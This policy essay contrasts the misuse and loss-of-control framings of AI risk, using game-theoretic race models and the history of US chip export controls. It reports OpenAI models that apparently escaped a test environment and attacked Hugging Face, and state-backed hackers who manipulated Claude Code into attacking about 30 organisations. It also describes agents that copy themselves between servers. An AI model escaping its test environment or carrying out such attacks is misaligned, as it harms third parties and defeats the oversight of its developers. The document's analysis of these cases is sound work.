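# Why the misuse framing of AI risk fits national rivalry and the loss-of-control framing does not

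## What the two framings claim and what each asks a government to do

Misuse and loss of control are two of the ways advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on a very large scale. Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system for attacks, for example in cyber or biological warfare. Loss of control is when AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. At the first summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments named both dangers in a joint declaration. A government that fears misuse can act against possible attackers, many of whom live abroad, but one that fears loss of control has to start with the companies that build the most capable systems. For the United States and China, which lead the field, those companies are domestic.

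### Attackers, runaway systems and the cases in between

Misuse is easier to picture than loss of control, because much of it is ordinary crime with better tools. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials and get passwords, information or money from their targets. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a Chinese-led group of experts, cites this as an example of misuse already under way.

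Security ministries worry about a larger scenario, in which a handful of people with no laboratory training set out to make a pathogen, and a frontier model (one among the most capable available at the time) answers their questions and helps them work out why each attempt failed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, note that several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices this kind of help. It remains hard to say how much the difficulty of getting materials would still hinder such a group.

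There is now a real, though small, case of loss of control too. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped the test environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers call this the first real-world instance of a loss-of-control scenario, and that the immediate consequences were limited.

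Whether the July Hugging Face attack counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and the attack falls well short of that. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) keeps the same strict wording on the ground that catastrophes need different planning from lesser failures. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions, found no common one, and proposed three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm, and people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, up to human extinction. The attack looks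 like a deviation on this scale.

The definition of loss of control matters politically. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. That definition is so wide that loss of control has already happened and somebody has to answer for it. A ministry with other priorities can put the problem off if it uses the strict definition, because loss of control is then still a hypothesis. Stix and colleagues also see a danger in a loose definition, because raising the alarm over minor failures would make the whole subject look speculative.

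Bengio and colleagues break the strict version down into three conditions. The system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. It must have a propensity to use them that way, either because someone directs it to or because its training left it with goals that conflict with what people intended. And it must run in an environment that gives it the opportunity, for example through access to cloud computing or permission to execute code and move money. They judged that existing systems did not meet the first condition, but their evidence predates December 2025, and models that break out of a test and into another company make that judgement seem less secure.

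Most of the political difference between misuse and loss of control comes from who can do something about each. Loss of control depends on how capable a system is, what its training rewards and what access it gets, all of which are decided by the people who build and run it. Misuse requires an attacker and a victim as well as a model, so a government can pursue the attacker or make the victim harder to attack while leaving the developer mostly alone.

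The line between misuse and loss of control is not sharp. Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals a model by copying its weights, the numerical parameters that define it. The developer has lost control of its product in the everyday sense, and Stix and colleagues point out that "loss of control" in American defence documents can mean this kind of loss, in which an adversary gets hold of an autonomous or nuclear weapon. But the thieves still control the model. If they use it for attacks, the harm is misuse, and it becomes loss of control only if the model stops following their instructions.

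A harder case arises when someone releases an AI agent (a system that carries out many-step tasks by itself) with instructions to copy itself from server to server, and then cannot call it back. This is misuse that leads to loss of control. The person may not be malicious. Bengio and colleagues mention people who think reducing human control over AI would be good, and people so attached to an AI system that they want to free it from its restrictions. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, make such a release easier, since nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

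At first, it was reasonable to assume that a criminal was behind even the July attack. Hugging Face reported it to the police before anyone there knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

### What a frame selects and whom it blames

When an event can be described in two ways, the choice of description has political consequences. Political scientists call this choice framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gives the standard account, in which framing means selecting some aspects of something and making them more noticeable. Frames typically define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. His example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the Cold War, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their atheistic aggression and suggested American support for the other side. Anyone who accepted this account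 of the problem, its cause and the moral judgment had more or less accepted the remedy.

Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which wording alone changed people's choices. Subjects chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same two programmes by the number who would die, only 22 percent chose it. The subjects were answering a hypothetical question with no other information, and a minister with a staff and an intelligence briefing is presumably harder to sway.

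Entman's other political example, the debate before the Gulf War of 1991, fits governments better. American leaders argued in public over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait lay outside the frame, so hardly anyone in power argued for it and news editors didn't consider it newsworthy. Similarly, officials who see the problem of AI as misuse may disagree fiercely about which foreigners should get which chips, but never discuss whether their own companies should build the next model. The loss-of-control frame, in turn, leaves out the rival who keeps building after everyone else has stopped.

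The step from cause to blame deserves a closer look. The political scientist Deborah Stone described it in an article on "causal stories" in Political Science Quarterly (1989). A causal story is an account of how a problem came about, and she distinguished four kinds, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* illustrates:

- *Accidental*: nobody is at fault, as with a hurricane.
- *Intentional*: someone knowingly did the harm, like the cigarette makers who went on selling after they had seen the evidence.
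- *Mechanical*: the harm comes through something without a will of its own that humans designed, programmed or trained.
- *Inadvertent*: a well-meant policy has consequences its makers did not want.

Misuse is an intentional story with a villain. Loss of control is usually an inadvertent story, in which a company tries to build something useful and ends up with something it cannot stop. The mechanical story fits loss of control less well than one would expect, because it concerns machines that produce the consequences their makers wanted. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of psychological research, finds that across cultures people blame intentional wrongs more than unintentional ones, even when the unintentional ones do severe damage. A politician who wants the public angry at somebody will therefore find the misuse story more useful.

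Two things complicate this. First, according to the same review, people also blame those who failed to foresee a harm that they could or should have foreseen. A developer that has published warnings about its own models, or watched one of them attack another company, would struggle to claim surprise the next time, and its case would start to resemble that of the cigarette makers. Second, the AI system itself can be treated as the intentional party. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of more than 1,600 risks from 65 existing classifications, allows for this by recording whether a human or an AI system causes each risk separately from whether the outcome is intentional. Popular talk of a "rogue AI" also treats the system this way, which gives loss of control a villain other than the company, to the company's convenience.

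The way people assign blame for a problem also does not determine policy. *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of decades of American newspaper coverage, found that journalists shifted from blaming the persistence of measles on people who did not know the value of vaccination (an inadvertent explanation) to blaming it on people who deliberately spread misinformation (an intentional one). Stone had associated intentional stories with conservatives, but vaccination policy over the same years moved in a liberal direction, towards more federal involvement and wider powers to require the vaccine. One therefore has to look at what a government does about AI, not only at what it says.

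Some frames also claim urgency by securitizing an issue, which means presenting it as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) traces the idea of securitization to Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other members of the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, who argued in the 1990s that political actors construct "security" and do not simply discover it as a fact. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real. Both AI dangers can be securitized, since people warn that either could cause mass death, but the exceptional measures would have different targets. A state already has armed forces, spies and sanctions to use against a foreign attacker. Emergency powers against loss of control would fall on domestic companies, whose products the same state may want for its own army.

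Side by side, the two framings look like this:

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An attack that AI makes cheaper, faster or possible for less skilled people | An AI system that people cannot correct or stop |
| Culprit | Hostile states, terrorists, criminals | The developer or operator, or in some tellings the system itself |
| Who must change behaviour | Attackers and their suppliers; possible victims, who need better defences | Companies that build and run frontier models, starting with those at home |
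| Tools | Export controls, protection of model weights against theft, policing, cyber and biological defences | Limits on training and release, compulsory testing, narrower permissions for AI systems, power to order a shutdown |
| Ministry in charge | Defence, intelligence, police, and the department that licenses exports | A technology regulator; the Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives the US Department of Energy the task of evaluating the risk |

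(An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before goods, software or access go to foreign persons.)

The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Fear of misuse can also lead to demands on a state's own developers. The companies that built the models did the work of adding the biological safeguards of 2025, and a government that feared misuse above all would have a strong reason to stop its own companies from publishing weights. Some responses to loss of control take a company some effort but hardly slow it down. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires frontier developers to identify, respond to and report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control. The two framings differ most in their strongest remedies, which are keeping technology from others in the case of misuse and holding back at home in the case of loss of control.

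### A claim about remedies and a claim about motives

The thesis to test has two parts, and people who argue about it often run them together.

The claim about remedies is that measures against misuse help a state compete with its rivals, while measures against loss of control make competing harder. Rival states care about relative gains, meaning gains measured against the other side's position. A denial measure, which withholds technology from others, can widen a state's lead even if the home country loses some sales. Self-restraint, meaning limits a government puts on the pace or scope of AI development in its own country, shrinks the lead unless the rival does the same. Whether the measures really have these effects is a question about incentives, which one could answer without knowing what any official thinks.

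The convenience explanation is that governments prioritise a risk more because its remedy suits their existing aims, including national rivalry, than because of what they believe about the risk. The competing belief explanation is that they prioritise the risk they sincerely judge more likely, more serious or better evidenced.

The claim about remedies could be true even if the claim about motives is false. A finance minister who wins votes by cutting an unpopular tax may also sincerely believe that the tax does harm. Officials have respectable grounds for putting misuse first. The World Internet Conference places misuse among the risks that already do tangible damage, and says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are insufficiently understood. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about loss of control, with some thinking it implausible and others thinking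 extinction possible. A careful reader of both documents could rank misuse first without considering the rivalry between China and America.

But the World Internet Conference also wants dangerous-capability tests and shutdown options in place before deployment wherever the harm would be widespread and hard to reverse, which is a reason to act on loss of control before the evidence is complete. Of the documents that Slattery and colleagues catalogued, 48 percent discuss AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, compared with 57 percent that discuss cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. These counts measure how much attention a risk gets rather than how dangerous it is, but they make it hard for a government to claim that nobody had raised loss of control.

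When a government's beliefs about AI risk and its convenience favor the same policy, its choice of that policy is weak evidence that either one motivated it. Its choice is more informative when the two conflict, as when a government says it fears loss of control but still will not slow its own companies, or when it slows them and accepts a weaker position.

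## Who pays for each remedy, shown as a game between two states

A state can stop selling chips to a rival on its own and keep most of the benefit. If it slows its own AI companies, it bears the losses alone, while everyone, including the rival, shares in the lower risk of a catastrophe. Two small games show how much this difference matters, using illustrative numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

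### Denial works without the rival's consent

Suppose a government is considering a ban on selling advanced chips to its rival. The ban has a cost *c*, mostly in lost sales. It brings a relative gain *g*, the value the government places on the rival falling further behind, and it prevents misuse that would do harm *m*. The government comes out ahead if *g* + *m* > *c*.

This condition does not depend on the rival's policy. Whether the rival races, slows down or bans exports of its own, the government gains *g* + *m* and loses *c*. With *g* = 5 and *c* = 3, the ban is worth having even if *m* = 0. A government that did not believe in the threat of AI-assisted terrorism would still adopt it, so adopting a denial measure does not prove that a government is worried about misuse.

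The rival may retaliate against the ban, and *c* should include the resulting damage. Suppose the rival stops selling a mineral that the home industry needs, and *c* rises to 7. The ban is then worthwhile only if preventing the misuse is worth more than 2. A government that still imposes the ban either takes misuse seriously or has misjudged its rival.

### Restraint depends on what the rival does

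Now take two states that can each race to build more capable AI or hold back. A loss-of-control catastrophe would cost each of them 100, whoever caused it. Its probability is 10% if both race, 9% if only one does and 1% if neither does. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth *L*, and a state that falls behind loses *L*. If both race, neither gets ahead. The expected cost of catastrophe is then 10, 9 or 1, and each state faces these payoffs:

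| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | −1 | −9 − *L* |
| **State races** | *L* − 9 | −10 |

If the rival holds back, the state gets *L* − 9 by racing and −1 by holding back, so it races if *L* is above 8. If the rival races, the state gets −10 by racing and −9 − *L* by holding back, so it races if *L* is above 1.

When *L* is above 8, each state therefore races, whatever the other does. Both end up with −10, although both would have had −1 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays silent, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent.

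When *L* is between 1 and 8, each state wants to do whatever the other does. This is a stag hunt, named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone, so each goes for the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same. The game has two stable outcomes, meaning that neither state can do better by changing course alone. Either both race or both hold back, and both states prefer the outcome in which both hold back.

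When *L* is below 1, holding back is best in any case.

Each threshold is the expected harm that a state adds by racing. A state that starts racing while its rival holds back raises the expected harm from catastrophe from 1 to 9, so it needs a gain of more than 8 to offset that. If the rival is already racing, joining in raises the expected harm only from 9 to 10. The total danger is then high, but the state can do little about it alone.

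Suppose both governments now come to believe that catastrophe is twice as likely, with probabilities of 20%, 18% and 2%. The thresholds double too:

| | Original probabilities | Doubled probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | *L* above 8 | *L* above 16 |
| Stag hunt | *L* between 1 and 8 | *L* between 2 and 16 |
| Restraint best in any case | *L* below 1 | *L* below 2 |

Coming to believe in the risk of losing control moves two states with *L* = 10 from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. But even in the stag hunt, each will race if it expects the other to, and with *L* = 20 both race regardless. A government can believe in a 20% chance of catastrophe and still refuse to slow down, so its refusal does not prove that it disbelieves in loss of control.

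Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the same conclusion with a different example, although they oppose racing. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States abstains, and it would consider that as bad as extinction, whatever the outcome. A government that cares above all about national survival will build superintelligence and accept the 10% risk.

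Denial can also be a prisoner's dilemma. If each state bans exports to the other with *g* = 5, *c* = 3 and *m* = 0, each gains 5 and loses 3 from its own ban, and loses 5 from the other's. Both end up 3 worse off than if neither had imposed a ban. A government can choose denial without the other's agreement, but that does not make it the wiser policy for the two states together.

### What makes racers cut corners

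The best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about precautions. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster for everyone.

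Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity adds relative gains to the model, since a hostile team values the same safe, working AI differently depending on who owns it.

In their model, when the range of capability is as wide as the range of safety, two fully hostile teams face a 50% chance of disaster if neither knows how capable any team is, including itself. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it from 50% to zero. If the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has reason to drop its precautions. The model is very simplified (teams choose once, and nobody can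 negotiate), so these percentages are not forecasts.

In a later model of such a race, investment in safety can increase the total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Hatz (2025) describes the model, published by Stafford and colleagues in 2022, in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. It combines the security fears of a nuclear arms race with the first-mover rewards of a patent race. Stafford and colleagues also found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

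Safer technology can also make the world more dangerous in the two-state illustration. Suppose *L* = 5 and the states trust each other and hold back, so the risk is 1%. Then a research breakthrough halves all the probabilities, to 5%, 4.5% and 0.5%. The threshold for a prisoner's dilemma falls from 8 to 4, which is below *L*, so both states now race and the risk rises to 5%.

However, that result depends on where *L* lies. If the states are already racing, halving a 10% risk is worth 5 to each of them, and either would pay up to 5 for it without any promise from the other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, recommend research of this kind. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about keeping AI under control. As a precedent, they cite the United States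 giving the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Some measures against loss of control are therefore worthwhile for a state acting alone, namely those that leave its pace of development unchanged.

### When fear of catastrophe is enough

Researchers have recently used several models to study at what point the danger makes restraint stable. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can stand in for people at most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace, and exactly one will build AGI first. A country improves its chance of being first by accelerating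 while its rival keeps to the baseline pace. If either accelerates, both suffer some harm.

They find a prisoner's dilemma when the increase in a country's chance of winning, multiplied by the advantage of being first over being second, exceeds the shared loss. Suppose acceleration raises a country's chance from 50% to 75% and being first is worth 40 more than being second. The expected gain from accelerating is then 10. Both countries accelerate if the shared loss is below 10. Above 10, the game becomes a stag hunt (they call it a coordination game), and both countries can stay at the baseline if each expects the other to.

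The shared harm they describe includes misuse and war between great powers as well as loss of control. A government that feared only the misuse of AI its own companies were rushing to build would have the same difficulty slowing them down, because the difficulty comes from the remedy, whichever danger it is meant to address.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. So if its rival is accelerating, a country loses nothing by joining in, and it always joins. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a bleaker argument from a similar assumption. He models a race that is already under way, in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would strike winner and loser alike. Each player then expects the same harm from catastrophe whether it waits or deploys, so the prospect deters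 neither player, however large the harm. He also finds that a larger catastrophe widens what he calls the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. He therefore doubts that smaller disasters would serve as a warning.

How far Tan's argument holds depends on whether one state's restraint lowers the risk while the other races. In the two-state illustration it does, a little, because the risk is 9% with one racer and 10% with two. If the risk were 10% in both cases, a state would join the race for any *L* above zero, however terrible the catastrophe. But a state deciding whether to start a race while its rival holds back would still raise the risk from 1% to 10%, so it would have to weigh the catastrophe. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, while he takes the rival's acceleration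 as given. His result is a strong argument against expecting one side to stop in the middle of a race, but a weaker one against an agreement to avoid the race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a moratorium as a game in which each of two states either pauses work on superintelligence, which carries no risk, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Under their formulas, racing is then the only stable outcome if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the technological uncertainty doubles, the thresholds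 drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances of winning.

They also find that a state with a comfortable lead may pause alone, since it will probably win anyway, while the state behind races because it has a chance to catch up. The two-state illustration leaves this case out because its states are identical. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find similar behaviour in a different model. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study. At intermediate levels both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader advances to a chosen point and then pauses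 until either safety research or its rival catches up.

They model firms that maximise profits, but think the results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that existential risks that accumulate on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation. Like the simple game, these models show that enough danger can make restraint rational, though Tan's also shows how this can fail once the race has begun. A government cannot learn from any of them how large the danger is.

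### Whether winning is worth as much as it seems

The analysis so far assumes there is a prize for winning the race, and *The Manhattan Trap* challenges that assumption. Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that advocates of racing need: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are well-informed, rational and mainly concerned with their own survival. They argue that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous.

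If superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would see a project to build it as a threat to its own existence and might attack before the project was finished. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew very fast, because otherwise others could keep up or intervene. Such fast growth would leave little time to develop methods of control. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge would hold the same overwhelming power at home, which Katzke and Futerman consider a threat to liberal democracy.

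They conclude that states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing alone is better than being left behind but far worse than mutual restraint.

Rendall and colleagues make a similar case without a formal model. Their three risks are that the United States could lose the race, that it could provoke a war, and that humanity could lose control of the result. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because it is hard to imagine one nuclear-armed state going to war with another over something that looks harmless. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

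Even a modest risk of war changes the game. If racing alone carries a 5% chance of a war that would lower the racer's payoff by 100, the expected payoff from racing alone falls by 5 and the threshold for a prisoner's dilemma rises from 8 to 13. Two states with *L* = 10 would then be in a stag hunt. The risk won't have this effect if officials ignore it, as they may well do if they expect to win quickly.

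The assumption that defeat is as bad as extinction is also questionable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which makes the same assumption in its model, concedes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. According to that paper, dropping the assumption could make states more tempted to break an agreement when catastrophe is unlikely, because a race that might end in defeat would look less terrible. But in Katzke and Futerman's example of the 10% and 20% risks, dropping it has the opposite effect. If conquest is less than half as bad as extinction, a 20% chance of conquest is better than a 10% chance of extinction, and the United States should abstain.

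### How much verification a stag hunt needs

A common objection to restraint is that nobody could check whether the other side was keeping its word. Checking would not help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each state prefers to race even when it is certain that the other has stopped. In a stag hunt, a state prefers to stop if it is confident enough, even without being certain, that the other will stop too.

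In the two-state illustration with *L* between 1 and 8, a state that holds back instead of racing gains 8 − *L* if the rival also holds back and loses *L* − 1 if the rival races. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold back is above (*L* − 1)/7. This threshold is 29% for *L* = 3, 57% for *L* = 5, and 86% for *L* = 7. If the probabilities of catastrophe double, the threshold for *L* = 5 drops to 21%. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs it is only 11%, which is why they say that verification could be far from perfect.

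Inspectors might not be able to provide even that much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. The problem is worst for technologies that are widely used and have similar civilian and military forms, so Katzke and Futerman, who draw on this argument, expect controls on AI in general to fail. They are more hopeful about controls on superintelligence, because they expect building it to require huge data centres that a rival could spot from outside. They admit that monitoring becomes harder if better algorithms allow smaller computers to be used. Rendall and colleagues think that is likely in the long run, and they also doubt that states would accept the monitoring.

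Inspections could also add to the danger, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Yet Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress for a time, since a cheat can build a larger lead before the other responds. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so knowing that a rival is close can only lead them to take fewer, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what they see. Ideally, an inspection regime should reveal whether a rival has started to race without revealing how near it is to winning. Chip counts can hardly do this, because the number of chips in use reveals something about both.

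Repeated interaction can make verification useful even where the one-off game is a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues consider two countries that keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. This threat can deter them from accelerating if they can detect cheating, if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and if steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because the first country to reach it ends the game and escapes punishment.

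With weak verification, the two states could also end up in a race that neither wants. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. In a stag hunt, a state races once it doubts enough that its rival will hold back. With *L* = 5, a state that lowers its estimate of that chance from 60% to 50% switches from holding back to racing.

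### States that want the lead for its own sake

Katzke and Futerman assume that states want to survive. Many states also want to be first, for prestige, markets or influence, and this undermines the case for restraint more than weak verification does.

The two-state illustration uses *L* both for what a lone racer gains and for what the other state loses, but only the gain determines whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that fears falling behind but sees no value in leading has no reason to race against a rival that has stopped, so it is in a stag hunt however great its fear. Greater fear does mean it needs more reassurance. If it would lose 20 by falling behind and gain nothing by leading, it should hold back only if it is more than 70% sure that its rival will too. A state that values the lead itself at more than 8 will race even with perfect verification.

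*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, makes the same point with a simpler model, in which there is no risk if nobody builds superintelligence. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom reaches 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. These thresholds depend on how much decision-makers value winning, but not on how bad it would be to lose the race. One commenter on the post points out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning very highly.

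In an extreme case, a state cares only about relative gains and judges every outcome by its own payoff minus its rival's. A catastrophe that lowers both payoffs by 100 leaves this difference unchanged, so the state ignores it. Racing alone then yields 2*L*, falling behind yields −2*L*, and the state races for any *L* above zero. No real government is likely to be so indifferent to its own destruction, but the closer a government comes to this attitude, the less any evidence about loss of control will affect its decision.

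Relative gains also affect which agreements a rival will accept. Suppose mutual restraint freezes the present ranking, which adds 5 to the leader's payoff and subtracts 5 from the other state's. The leader now races only if *L* is above 13, but the state behind races if *L* is above 3. The state behind may therefore see a trap in a proposal that the leader considers generous. Hatz recounts the case of the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study she reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They contrast it with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else.

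## How the misuse framing leads to export controls and defensive programmes

A government that worries about hostile people using AI can name an adversary, identify something the adversary needs and cannot easily make, and withhold it. Because some of it will get through anyway, the government can also try to build defences faster than the adversary can build attacks.

The policy that follows from the misuse framing depends on who is expected to misuse AI. Amateurs who want a frontier model's help with a pathogen need access to a model that somebody else has trained, not chips of their own. The obvious way to stop them is therefore through the developer, who can screen customers, train the model to refuse and guard the weights. A hostile state may want to train its own models and run them at scale, which takes very large numbers of advanced chips, so a policy against it falls mainly on chip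 makers and their foreign customers. Since 2022 the United States has concentrated on China and on chips.

### Chips as the bottleneck

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. Companies needed a licence to sell such chips to China, to supply a Chinese supercomputer, or to equip a Chinese factory that made chips above a certain level of sophistication. If a Chinese company owned the factory, BIS would deny the licence by default. Americans also needed a licence to help any such factory make chips.

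US officials justified the export controls on advanced chips by citing hostile use. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), they said that China used these chips and supercomputers to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and decisions, and commit human rights abuses. One official added that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was using the same capabilities to monitor its own citizens. The officials had an army in mind as the attacker, and the announcement, made the month before ChatGPT came out, does not mention terrorists or criminals with access to a model.

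Some observers thought these reasons did not fully explain the measure. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, quotes an analyst who expected the economic damage to China to be far out of proportion to the military concerns and thought the real aim was to keep China from becoming an economic equal. Gina Raimondo and Janet Yellen, then the secretaries of commerce and the treasury, denied any such aim.

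Kot's explanation makes the dispute harder to settle. Since the 1990s, American officials had approved exports for civilian use in China and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its army. That policy worked only if they could tell civilian buyers from military ones. As China's leaders tied private companies more closely to the state, and civilian industry to the arms industry, officials lost confidence that they could make that distinction. They moved from refusing particular buyers to refusing the whole country. If Kot is right, a ban motivated only by fear of misuse will look much like one meant to hold back a competitor, because both deprive the civilian economy of chips. Kot warns that the argument is based on a single case.

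### The argument as a senator would hear it

Three years later, Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at the American AI company Anthropic, laid out all four steps in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) named the Chinese Communist Party as the adversary and argued that it wanted to dominate the most critical technologies and had no interest in coexistence.

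He called access to chips, and to the tools for making them, the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap, because China lagged seriously only in computing power. The best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers probably made around a hundred times as many of them. But China had added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity generation in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. It also produced far more graduates in science and engineering, and its manufacturing base was more than twice as large. Electricity and engineers may matter as much as chips in the long run, but American officials cannot withhold them from China.

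On denial, Chhabra wanted the American government to keep the country's most advanced chips, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, out of China, along with chips that came close to them, including Nvidia's older H200. He wanted American allies to tighten their controls on chip-making equipment, including spare parts and servicing. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries or using American models over the internet. In September 2025, Anthropic had already cut off companies anywhere in the world with majority owners in China or other restricted places.

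Chhabra's evidence for the danger was an espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected that month. According to Chhabra, hackers backed by the Chinese state manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for the larger decisions. To counter such attacks, he proposed better AI for defence.

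The campaign is strong evidence that states will misuse AI, but it gives little support to chip controls. The hackers used an American company's product over the internet, which they could have done even if China had no advanced chips. Better screening and monitoring by Anthropic might have stopped them earlier. Chip controls are instead meant to keep China from having its own model as good as Claude, where no American company could see what users were doing.

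Chhabra also mentioned "misaligned behavior", in which AI systems do not behave as their makers intend, but only as a risk of Chinese models. He complained that leading Chinese developers did not usually publish tests for it. To address this, he proposed voluntary standards for trusted AI, which he expected would lead allied countries to prefer American models. Every recommendation he made would have helped American AI developers, including his employer, Anthropic, compete against Chinese ones, although Anthropic had given up some revenue by turning customers away.

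### Why Washington sold the H200 anyway

Six days after the testimony, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The government would take a 25% fee, as JD Supra reported, and the offer included a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD. The argument from misuse does not lead to this decision, since the adversary and the bottleneck had not changed since the week before.

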